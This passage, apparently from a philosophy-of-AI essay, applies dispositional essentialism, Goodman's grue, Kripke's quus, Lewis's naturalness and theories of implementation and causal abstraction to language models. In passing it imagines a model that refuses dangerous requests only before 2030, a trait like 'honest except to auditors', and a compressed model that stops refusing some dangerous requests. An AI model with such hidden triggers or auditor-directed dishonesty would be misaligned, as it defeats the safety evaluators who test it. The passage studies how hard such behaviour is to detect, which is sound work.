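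Coates argues that orthodox dispositional essentialism, applied to minds, rules out the Intuitive View. It therefore suits "Strong AI", the claim that an algorithmic agent could have every mental property that people have. But he explores a theory on which a property's purely qualitative nature can help to ground dispositions. The definition of a sphere doesn't mention rolling, yet a billiard ball is disposed to roll partly because it is spherical. Similarly, the way pain feels might give someone in pain a reason to avoid it, and a rational agent would respond to that reason.

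This works only if being rational is more than having a list of dispositions such as avoiding pain, because otherwise the dispositions alone would explain the behaviour, and the feeling would play no part. Coates therefore borrows from Lowe the idea of an open-ended power to act for reasons. Human behaviour would then have a quite different basis from that of any algorithm. Coates doesn't defend this position, and he admits that it depends on controversial claims about reasons and the will.

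Coates's premise that dispositions alone determine an artificial agent's behaviour is plausible for the program but not for the machine. The layout of the chips is as categorical as the shape of a ball, so on the theory he explores, it should help ground what the machine does. Coates could correctly answer that a chip's layout is not a mental property. But then the difference between people and machines is the open-ended power, which the theory assumes people have. Someone who thinks a brain also moves from state to state by physical dispositions has no reason yet to accept this contrast.

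Kimpton-Nye (2025), in *Algorithmic AI Consciousness*, a draft paper, accepts that AI systems are dispositional through and through. On his account, a model's disposition to assign certain numbers to the word "cat" is no different in kind from a vase's disposition to shatter. He denies that this prevents AI systems from being conscious:

1. Current AI systems consist of dispositional properties.
2. Dispositional properties can realise categorical ones.
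3. Phenomenal properties, such as the feel of pain, are categorical.
4. So the dispositional nature of AI systems is no obstacle in principle to their having phenomenal properties.

He relies on Bird and Yates for the second premise. One of Bird's examples is aromaticity, which a molecule has because of the arrangement of its bonds and electrons. If the basic properties of physics are powers, powers realise this structural property. Kimpton-Nye adds that the realised property helps to determine the identity of the powers that realise it. In a conscious AI system, feelings and dispositions would depend on each other, so feelings would help to explain behaviour, as the Intuitive View requires.

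The examples do not support the second premise in the form Kimpton-Nye needs. On Yates's account, an object is spherical because its parts and their relations meet the specification that every point on its surface is the same distance from the centre. Those parts have positions as well as powers. An algorithm doesn't give anything a position, and the same program can run on chips with very different layouts. Kimpton-Nye answers the objection that algorithms are more abstract than charge by saying that charge, understood as a power, is also only a relation between stimulus and manifestation. However, his earlier book with Friend distinguishes dispositions, which we may ascribe without metaphysical commitment, from powers, which are constituents of the world that explain why those ascriptions are true. A server that runs a program certainly has the program's dispositions, but it doesn't follow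 that the program's steps are powers.

Pain also lacks an agreed specification like the one for a sphere, so we have nothing to check a set of dispositions against. Some categorical properties have dispositional realisers, but this does not show that every categorical property can have one. These objections do not refute Kimpton-Nye's more cautious conclusion that nobody has ruled out machine consciousness just by pointing out that programs are algorithms. He says that he has not shown that any current system is conscious.

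His claim that feelings explain behaviour is harder to defend. We can identify a disposition to refuse by the request and the refusal, both of which are text. If text is enough to give the disposition its identity, a feeling isn't needed to do so. Kimpton-Nye answers a similar objection by suggesting that text may not be a genuine property of the right kind, but this gives no positive reason to bring in feelings. There is also a tension with the 2023 book, which treats mutual grounding as a serious threat to dispositional essentialism, though it notes that philosophers dispute whether grounding can run in both directions.

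### Which changes a model survives

People also call a property "essential" if a particular thing must keep it to remain itself. Developers constantly change models, and it isn't obvious when the result is still the same model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the modal sense, an essential property is one the thing could not exist without. In the other, it is part of what the thing is.

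Fine (1994) argues in "Essence and Modality" that a thing can have a property necessarily without having it essentially. If Socrates exists, he necessarily belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates. Belonging to that set is not part of what Socrates is, although having him as a member is part of what the set is. Socrates is also necessarily such that 2 + 2 = 4, which tells us nothing about him in particular.

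The distinction matters especially for models, because truths about mathematical objects are all necessary. Suppose "the model" means a list of weights. Given the architecture, it is a necessary truth that this list yields a refusal on a certain prompt, so in the modal sense the refusal is essential to the list, and so is every other output. In Fine's sense, what the list is consists only in having these numbers in this order. If "the model" instead means the function from texts to probabilities, its outputs are exactly what it is, and the weights are one way of computing it. A third possibility is that the model is a line of descent, which continues as developers modify it. These candidates give different results for the same changes:

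| Change | Same weights? | Same function? | Same line of descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden units | No | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Almost never | Yes |
| Compression to lower precision | No | Almost never | Yes |
| Retraining from a new random seed | No | Almost never | No |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. Unlike a person, a model can be copied, so one developer may fine-tune it into a patient tutor while another turns a copy into an aggressive debt collector. If each were still the original model and had only learned something, as it is natural to say, the two would be identical to each other, and they plainly aren't. They can still be versions of one model, as siblings are members of one family.

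Compression replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list, which has 16 values if the new format uses four bits. The outputs usually change a little, and engineers normally treat the result as the same model in a smaller file. Allowing a small difference, for example in 1% of answers to a fixed set of questions, may be sensible for a particular purpose. It cannot define identity, though, because a hundred successive changes, each within the limit, could alter every answer.

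Retraining from a new seed uses the same data, code and architecture but starts from different random weights. The two networks can exist side by side and may represent their inputs quite differently, even if they score equally well. Suppose that, by an extraordinary coincidence, they ended up with identical weights. They would be one model if a model is a list of weights or a function, but two if a model essentially comes from a particular training run. Inspecting the weights could not settle which view is right, because the networks would differ only in their history.

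Structure alone settles a model's identity only if "model" means the weights or the function. If it means a line of descent, we also need the history, and if it means whatever carries a commercial name such as "Claude", we need to know which products the company gave that name. We can use Fine's distinction to work out what belongs to the nature of each candidate, but not to decide which candidate "model" should mean.

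A safety evaluator can often leave open whether a changed model is still the same model. If a model is compressed after she has tested it, she needs to know which of its dispositions changed, and she can run the tests again. The compressed version might refuse only 97 of 100 dangerous requests that the original always refused, and the three it doesn't refuse are a safety problem whether or not it counts as the same model.

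## Natural properties and the description of behaviour

An evaluator who sends a model 100 dangerous requests and gets 100 refusals will normally report that the model refuses dangerous requests. Her report covers requests she never sent, and it implies that if the model ever complies, it will have departed from its usual rule. Nelson Goodman's famous puzzle applies to the claim about untested requests, and Saul Kripke's applies to the claim about departures.

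### Green and grue

In 1954 Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Before t, every emerald that people have examined is both green and grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies that they are blue. Similarly, 100 refusals fit both "the model refuses dangerous requests" and "the model refuses dangerous requests dated before 2030 and grants later ones". An evaluator can rule out this rival by putting a later date in the prompt, but other rivals will fit the larger set of tests, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

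The weights determine which of these rival descriptions is true, since they fix the probability that the model refuses a request dated 2031, whether or not anyone has sent it. The grue problem therefore concerns what an evaluator can infer from a limited number of tests. Kripke's puzzle, by contrast, would remain even if the evaluator knew the model's output on every possible input.

### A network that loses a carry

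In 1982 Kripke asked what makes it true that someone who uses the word "plus" means addition. He invented a rival function, quus. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, x quus y equals x + y if the sum is below 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a woman has only ever worked out sums below 57, so all her answers fit both functions. If she now gives 5 as the answer to 50 + 10, we could say that she has added badly or that she has computed quus correctly. Her dispositions to answer don't settle which, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

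The same question arises for a neural network. Imagine one that adds correctly except that it loses any carry that has to travel more than eight places. It correctly gives 100,000,000 for 99,999,999 + 1, but it gives 0 for 999,999,999 + 1. With two random strings of nine digits, it goes wrong only if the last column produces a carry (a chance of 0.45) and each of the other eight columns adds up to exactly 9 (a chance of 0.1 each). That happens about once in 220 million sums. Let us call the function it computes "short-carry addition". We can then describe the network as an adder that very rarely errs, or as a perfect computer of short-carry addition. The argument that its weights don't decide between these descriptions runs as follows:

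1. The weights fix the network's output for every pair of numbers.
2. "It adds, with rare errors" and "it computes short-carry addition, without errors" both fit all of these outputs.
3. At most one of these descriptions gives the rule the network follows, since they disagree about whether 0 is an error.
4. Nothing in the network's outputs or internal computation makes 0 an error or a correct answer.
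5. Neither function is in itself better suited than the other to be the network's rule.
6. So the weights do not fix which rule the network follows.

We could reject premise 4 by saying that a network's rule is whatever function it computes. Then 0 is the correct answer, but it also follows that no network ever makes a mistake, and that a broken calculator correctly computes a different function. A more promising approach is to look at how the network works. Perhaps each layer passes carries along by one more column, and the network has only eight layers. It would then be natural to call it an adder that has too few layers. But someone could reply that a network with a ninth layer would be a different network, and that this one does everything its eight layers are for.

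Others would reject premise 3. They would say that 0 is an error relative to addition but correct relative to short-carry addition, and that there is no further fact about which rule the network really follows. This seems reasonable for a toy network, but it means that whether an output is an error depends on the interpreter.

The developer's purpose also gives an answer. If she trained the network on correct sums because she wanted an adder, 0 is a mistake. This reply is consistent with all the premises, because her purpose is not in the weights. Another developer who wanted to imitate a faulty adding machine could end up with exactly the same weights, and for him 0 would be right.

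### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), answered Kripke by denying the counterpart of premise 5. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things which share them are really alike. The perfectly natural properties are the basic ones that physics aims to discover, such as unit charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these. Addition is far from perfectly natural, but Lewis thought that cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of computing quus are not, and he called quus "worse by a disjunction".

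So if a person's thoughts and behaviour fit both addition and quus, she intends to add by default. She could still intend to compute quus, but only if she thought or said something that fit addition badly, such as an announcement that she would use quus from tomorrow.

Lewis used the same idea to answer an argument by Hilary Putnam, and returned to that argument in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Putnam had pointed out that if the world contains enough things, almost any consistent theory comes out true on some perverse assignment of meanings to its words. Lewis replied that the right interpretation balances fit with what people say against the naturalness, or "eligibility", of the meanings it assigns. For Lewis, this constraint is part of what it is to have a meaning. It does not hold because we adopt it, since we would have to adopt it in words or thoughts that themselves needed interpreting.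 He applied the constraint to beliefs and desires too, and it might also limit how researchers may match a network's activations to an algorithm.

If Lewis is right, a description can go beyond a network's outputs without depending on who gives it. Two identical networks would have the same most eligible description, since the ranking of properties would be the same even if there were no people. We have to extend his view to apply it to networks, because he was explaining what a person intends, and an adding network may intend nothing.

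A bigger difficulty is that short-carry addition treats every column in the same way, whereas quus has an arbitrary exception. Each digit of a short-carry answer depends on at most nine columns, while a digit of a true sum can depend on every column to its right. If we describe the network in terms of columns and layers, short-carry addition may therefore have a simpler definition than true addition. Lewis's reply is weakest in the most important cases, because the mistakes of real networks presumably come from limits like this more often than from stray exceptions.

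### Honesty and the choice of language

The length of a definition depends on the language it is written in. If "green" and "blue" are basic words, defining "grue" requires a clause about time. Goodman pointed out that if we instead started with "grue" and "bleen", which reverses the two colours, "green" would need the clause. Lewis avoids this dependence by allowing only predicates for perfectly natural properties. But Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, notes that a language needs more than a list of properties. We also need words such as "not" and "every", and a way to measure length, such as counting the connectives.

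Theodore Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), extends naturalness from properties to every category of word. On this view, the best language, which he calls "Ontologese", is one in which each piece of vocabulary stands for something perfectly natural. This gives definitions a privileged vocabulary, but it also requires us to accept, for example, that "and" might match the world's structure better than "or" does.

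Even the best language may not help with a trait like honesty. To define honesty in terms of charge and mass, we would first have to define assertion and belief in those terms. Sider worried in 1995 that green and grue may have only infinite definitions, in which case they would be equally natural on Lewis's measure. So would "honest" and "honest except to auditors", since adding a clause to an infinite definition doesn't make it longer. We could repair this by counting a property as less natural than another if it adds an exception to the other. That would explain why the auditor version seems contrived.

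But most disagreements about honesty do not concern contrived exceptions. Evaluators may disagree about whether a true but misleading answer is dishonest, and neither of their definitions is the other with an exception added. Both definitions are extremely far removed from the properties physics describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that on views like Lewis's we should expect widespread indeterminacy where no candidate meaning is much more natural than the others, and honesty looks like such a case.

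There may also be no single ranking of properties that does everything Lewis wanted, as Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest. Being electrically charged is presumably more natural than being green, yet we don't need to observe fewer emeralds to support a generalisation about their charge than one about their colour. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) explores versions of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that don't use perfectly natural properties.

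Discoveries about mechanisms might do more than definitions to settle what a word for a trait means. Williams gives the example of "mass", which before the twentieth century fitted both rest mass and a quantity that grows with a body's speed. We now take Newton to have been talking about rest mass, because it is the more interesting property in physics. If researchers found one mechanism behind nearly everything that people call deception in language models, "deceptive" might similarly turn out to mean having that mechanism. Or the word might cover several mechanisms, as "jade" was found by Alexis Damour to cover two different minerals. The "evil" direction seems closer to the jade case, since Chen and colleagues broke it down into separate features.

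### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's own solution to the problem of grue relies on entrenchment rather than natural properties. He said that "green" is entrenched because people have often used it in successful predictions, while hardly anyone has predicted anything with "grue". "Adds" is likewise far more entrenched than "computes short-carry addition", which gives us a reason to call 0 a mistake. But the argument's conclusion still stands, because our habits of prediction are not in the network's weights. "Honest" is also entrenched, but mainly for people, and Han and colleagues' questionnaire results give us little reason to assume that its record of successful prediction carries over to models.

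Quine suggested that a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble because it is of the same kind as things that have dissolved. Van Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural kinds and dispositions*, develop this into an analysis. On their account, an object x is disposed to M in C if x belongs to a natural kind k whose members have a relatively high causal power to M in C. A mushroom that nobody has tasted is edible because it is a chanterelle. If nothing else causes both membership of k and M, and if being a k never prevents M, the causal power is

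power = [P(M | k) − P(M | not k)] / [1 − P(M | not k)]

where both probabilities are for cases in which C holds. Suppose the models in one family flatter users who ask for praise 90% of the time, and other models do so 60% of the time. The family's power to flatter is then (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 0.75. If the other models flatter 85% of the time, the family's power falls to about 0.33, although its own behaviour is the same. So whether we call its members disposed to flatter depends partly on what we compare them with, and van Rooij and Schulz accept that the right comparison may depend on context.

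Van Rooij and Schulz also accept that their analysis fails when the members of a kind vary a lot. A particular St. Bernard may be dangerous even though most St. Bernards aren't. For such cases they replace the natural kind with a group of extremely similar things. Exact copies of a model form such a group, but knowing what the copies would do is the same as knowing what the model would do. All the fine-tuned versions of a model form a more useful group, since a developer could predict a new version's behaviour from the others. But a little further training can change a model's behaviour drastically, as it did when researchers trained a model to write insecure code. Van Rooij and Schulz leave open whether natural kinds are real or only our way of organising the world, so we cannot use their analysis to determine which groupings of models or replies are natural.

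### Whether different learners find the same categories

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most things affect what is far away from them only through a small amount of information. A tank of gas contains far too many molecules to track, but a few quantities such as its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects elsewhere. Many different kinds of learner should therefore discover the same summaries, and Wentworth expects these to largely include ordinary human concepts. If our categories were only habits, we would instead expect learners with different histories to arrive at different ones. Wentworth's kind of naturalness suits trees and chairs better than Lewis's does, because it doesn't require us to define a tree in terms of charge and mass.

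Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They treat images and text as projections of one underlying reality, and conjecture that neural networks trained on either will represent it in increasingly similar ways as the networks grow and their data and tasks become more varied. To compare a vision model with a language model, they showed pictures to one and gave the captions to the other. They then measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models' activations. Better language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models.

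The overlap was modest, with the best scores around 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot. If each item has ten neighbours in a set of a thousand, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance, while two models that score 0.16 share between one and two of the ten.

Part of the trend might come from how researchers measure similarity. They often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two networks with 24 layers have 576 possible pairs of layers and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairs of items. After the correction, shared neighbours still increased with model size,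 but most of the growth in centered kernel alignment, which compares the whole arrangement of items, disappeared. They concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

This conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the use of a maximum over layers can remove the global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends to some global relations between items, but weakens at every scale as the test for agreement about distances becomes stricter. Networks seem to agree more about which items are close together than about how close they are.

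Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree much less with each other than models of the same type do. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence is coarse-grained and that the real difficulty lies in fine distinctions of meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) examines some of these distinctions, including paraphrases and sentences with different names substituted, and concludes that its findings qualify broad readings of the hypothesis. The difference between a lie and an honest mistake is also a fine distinction, so agreement about pictures of dogs and cars is little evidence that models would agree on what counts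 as dishonest.

### Shared data or shared world

Networks could also converge because people choose their training data. People photograph things they have words for, and captions use those words, so a network trained on photographs or captions may learn human categories. Convergence would then be evidence that the categories are entrenched, in Goodman's sense, rather than natural. Training vision models without captions does not fully remove this influence, because people still choose what to photograph.

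*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the variety of tasks drives convergence. If the tasks together cover the structure underlying the data, networks can arrive at a shared representation that matches reality, even with limited resources. On this account, shared training partly explains the convergence, but the result is not arbitrary. But people usually choose the tasks too, so a better test would be whether the same groupings appear with sensors and goals that human interests did not shape.

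Even then, agreement would not show that the groupings are natural in Lewis's sense. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that networks share some structure from the claims that this structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. Shared neighbours are evidence for the first two claims. If models also get better at their tasks as they converge, that is some evidence of accuracy, but it does not show that the shared structure is fundamental. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

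*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. Suppose a pattern of activation appears whenever a network is shown a horse, and also when it is shown certain cows in the dark. The pattern may represent horses, in which case the network is wrong about the cows, or it may represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark, in which case the network makes no error. This is Kripke's puzzle again, and agreement between networks doesn't solve it if they all respond to those cows as they do to horses.

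Agreement among networks helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose engineers train a hundred adders with various architectures, and each gets a different handful of rare sums wrong. "It adds, with rare errors" then describes all of them and predicts the next one well, whereas the exact function that one network computes is little help in predicting the others. This is a reason to call a network's odd answers errors, but the reason depends on the other ninety-nine networks and on the correct sums on which the engineers trained them all. If all hundred stopped carrying after eight places, that rule would predict the next network's answers better than ordinary addition would.

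## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Two adding networks could give the same answers, mistakes included, even if one works column by column and the other has memorised a table of sums. To say which algorithm a network uses, we need to know what it takes for a physical system, or a network running on one, to implement an algorithm. A simple answer is that a system implements an algorithm if its states can be matched with the algorithm's steps and occur in the same order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that nearly everything meets this condition for nearly every algorithm.

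### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's argument concerns finite automata. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. His example has two states, A and B, and simply alternates between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which goes roughly as follows for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

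1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly.
2. So we can let s₁ cover all the states the rock is in during the first minute, s₂ those of the second minute, and so on up to s₇, without any overlap.
3. Let the rock be in state a when it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b when it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
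4. Then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a.
5. If we match a with A and b with B, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.
6. So the rock implements the automaton.

The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. Putnam concluded that running the right program is not enough for having a mind, since rocks would then have minds. In the early 1990s, John Searle similarly claimed that, under some interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He inferred that computational descriptions are relative to an observer. If he is right, the claim "this network compares the two pairs" depends so heavily on the interpreter that it could equally well be made about a wall.

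Lewis might object that "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is as unnatural as "grue". Chalmers doesn't make this objection, because he doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states would be enough to defeat the argument. He thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, in its assumption about what implementation requires.

### What the rock would have done

The states s₁ to s₇ only record what the rock did in those seven minutes. The automaton's rule covers more, since it gives the next state whenever the machine is in A. According to Chalmers, a system implements the rule only if it would go into b if it were in a, however it got there.

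The rock doesn't satisfy this condition. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on the list. Putnam argued that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he also took as given everything that acts on the rock during that next minute. Chalmers regards this as hardly better than assuming the next state itself.

An automaton usually also has rules for states it doesn't enter on a given run. Suppose Putnam's automaton has two more states, C and D, and would alternate between them if it started in C. Nothing in the rock's seven minutes corresponds to C. The mapping covers only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. We would make the same mistake with a neural network if we recorded its activations on one input, labelled them with the steps of an algorithm, and concluded that the network runs that algorithm.

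Putnam had anticipated an objection about counterfactuals and replied that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his don't need this notion, because they require the system to go from state a to state b in all or nearly all situations, whether or not those situations resemble the actual one. Searle's wall doesn't meet this requirement either. Even if some pattern of molecules matched a run of WordStar, it almost certainly would not have changed in the right way if the user had pressed a different key.

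### Clocks, records and separate parts

Counterfactuals alone are not enough, as Chalmers shows by repairing Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. For each dial position, we match the clock's successive readings with the states that the automaton would go through from a different starting state. All the counterfactuals are then true, at least if the clock never runs down, so an object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

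Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe anything interesting. If an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input, so a clock, which ignores inputs, is not enough to implement it. But a system that records all its inputs is in a different state after each possible sequence of them, and we can match each of those states with the state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. A system with a record and a dial therefore implements every automaton that would give the same outputs. For example, if such a system always printed 0, it would implement a program that tests whether each input is a prime number and then prints 0 either way.

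This result would be a problem for claims about chatbots. A chatbot has a record of its inputs, because the program feeds the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If this were all that implementation required, then once we knew a chatbot's replies, we could learn almost nothing more from its internal structure about which algorithm it runs.

Chalmers therefore proposes combinatorial state automata. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the rule gives each component's next value from the current components and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and the system would follow the rule for every combination of component values.

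To see why this helps, imagine a machine with three regions, each keeping its own copy of the record. Suppose we set the first region to the state it would have after one series of inputs, and the other two to the states they would have after a different series. The automaton's rule specifies how the first component should then change in response to the other two. But the first region just adds the next input to its own record, so it will generally end up in the wrong state.

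We could avoid this failure by having each region copy the records of all three regions at every step. The records would triple in length each time, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Nobody could build this machine, but Chalmers admits it meets his definition and thinks it shouldn't count. He suggests also requiring that one uniform mechanism underlie each transition, but he doesn't work out the details.

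He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, since an ordinary computer may move a program's data around its memory. But if we drop the requirement completely, anything that implements a simple automaton, whose states have no parts, will also implement the corresponding complex one. This is a practical problem for trained neural networks, which rarely keep different pieces of information in different units.

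Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense, because most systems implement several automata and we choose which to mention. Whether a system implements a given automaton doesn't depend on our choice.

### Machinery that does nothing

On this account, what a system is computing now depends partly on what it would do with inputs that never arrive. Some philosophers find this hard to accept when the computation is supposed to produce a mind. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues for a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This threatens computational theories of mind only if the trace is what matters for having a mind.

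Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives a reason to think so. He assumes that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity in their brain at that time. If so, placing an object nearby that doesn't interact with the brain can't change the experience. Maudlin then asks us to compare two machines. Klara runs a program that is supposed to produce some conscious experience, and can run it on any input. Olympia, a contraption that *Conscious Computations* describes as made of pipes, tanks, water and a hose, only goes through the states that Klara would go through on one particular input, τ. As *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* explains, Maudlin next imagines placing a copy of Klara beside each of Olympia's steps, ready to take over if the input turns out not to be τ. The argument is then:

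1. Olympia alone can't respond properly to any input but τ, so it isn't really computing. On the computational theory, it is not conscious.
2. With the copies of Klara attached, the machine responds correctly to every input, so it is running the program. On the computational theory, it is conscious.
3. When the input is τ, the copies do nothing, and the physical activity is the same with or without them.
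4. The same physical activity produces the same experience.
5. So the computational theory is false, or the assumption about activity is.

The fourth step is plausible for pain, but we have no reason to accept its counterpart for algorithms. Whether a car has working brakes depends on parts that may not be moving at the moment, and whether a network compares two pairs could likewise depend on parts that are idle. So Maudlin's argument shows at most that consciousness can't depend on implementation in the way the theory claims, not that idle machinery is irrelevant to implementation.

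*Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (Klein, 2008) defends the computational theory by rejecting the first step. It treats implementation as dispositional, so that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. A system can then implement a program running on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. Olympia might be running the program on τ all along, and the idle copies would add nothing to that run.

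Limiting implementation to a range of inputs is useful for describing networks, whether or not it helps with consciousness. The adder that loses a carry after eight places could implement ordinary column-by-column addition on all sums without such long carries, which is nearly all sums. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm should therefore specify the range of inputs. The smaller the range, the less we learn from the claim, and if it covers only one input, we learn nothing about what the network does with any other.

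### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues agree with Chalmers that a system must match an algorithm's causal structure, and they say what a match is in terms of causal models, the sets of variables and equations that Pearl uses for counterfactuals. For the hierarchical equality task with objects coded as 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm has inputs A₁ to A₄ and three further variables:

B₁ := 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

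B₂ := 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

C := 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

A neural network is a causal model with a variable for each unit, and a combinatorial state automaton is a causal model with a variable for each component.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, as in Pearl's theory. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is 0. If we set B₁ to 1 and change nothing else, C becomes 1. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant is the value the variable takes on another input. We run the model on a "source" input, record the variable's value, then run the model on a "base" input with the variable fixed at that value. Any source input whose first two objects match gives B₁ the value 1.

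To compare the algorithm with a network, we assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units, in such a way that no unit belongs to two groups. We may leave some units out. For each group we also need a map from its activations to the variable's values. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the maps cover,

map(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under map(i)

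We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. In mathematical terms, the two operations commute. This condition applies to interventions as well as to what actually happened, so it rules out Putnam's mapping. The separate groups of units correspond to Chalmers's separate regions.

Real networks rarely meet the condition perfectly, so researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* defines as the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

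### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network that solves the task for objects coded as 0 or 1. It uses the function ReLU(n), which returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first two objects match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. The units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are:

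k₁ = ReLU((h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄))

k₂ = ReLU((h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂))

k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

We read y = 0 as "the relations agree" and any positive y as "the relations differ".

Geiger and colleagues print the last two output weights as 0.99, without the minus signs, but this must be a slip. With positive weights, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give y = 1.98, which means "differ", even though neither pair matches and so the relations agree. *Causal Abstraction* gives a larger version of the example, whose output formula subtracts the corresponding terms.

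On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The network correctly classifies the input as "differ".

We assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. Each variable counts as 1 if its two units are equal and as 0 if they aren't. We then perform an interchange intervention with (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source. Its first pair matches, so its values for h₁ and h₂ are (0, 0). If we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 1) again and replace h₁ and h₂ with these values, the whole first layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0) and y is 0, so the network now outputs "agree". This matches the algorithm, in which setting B₁ to 1 when B₂ is 1 makes C equal to 1.

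We can check every other interchange intervention on these two groups at once. The second layer depends only on the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is either 0 or 1 on every input. That leaves four cases:

| h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁ and B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Agree | 1 and 1 | Agree |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Differ | 0 and 1 | Differ |
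| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Differ | 1 and 0 | Differ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Agree | 0 and 0 | Agree |

The match is perfect, so the network implements the algorithm. The version in *Causal Abstraction* has three shapes and more units, and a program checks over half a million interchange interventions on it.

The match depends on using only values that some input produces. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1, since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If we set both to 1 by hand while the second pair matches, they count as a matching pair under the map because they are equal, so the algorithm predicts "agree". But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network answers "differ". We must therefore leave (1, 1) out of the map, which the definition allows. When researchers steer a real model by adding a vector to its activations, they may push it into states that no input produces, where a well-tested algorithm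 can give wrong predictions.

The example also shows why a trace isn't enough. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), all the hidden units and the output are 0. A network whose weights are all 0 would go through the same states on this input and give the same correct answer. The two networks would behave differently only on other inputs or under interventions.

Interventions can also distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues considered two rival algorithms. The small network also implements the one that computes only whether the first pair matches, because we can ignore the group for B₂ and let the final step compare the last two objects. It doesn't implement the one that registers which object came first, because its hidden units have the same values whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1).

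### Why trained networks need a rotation

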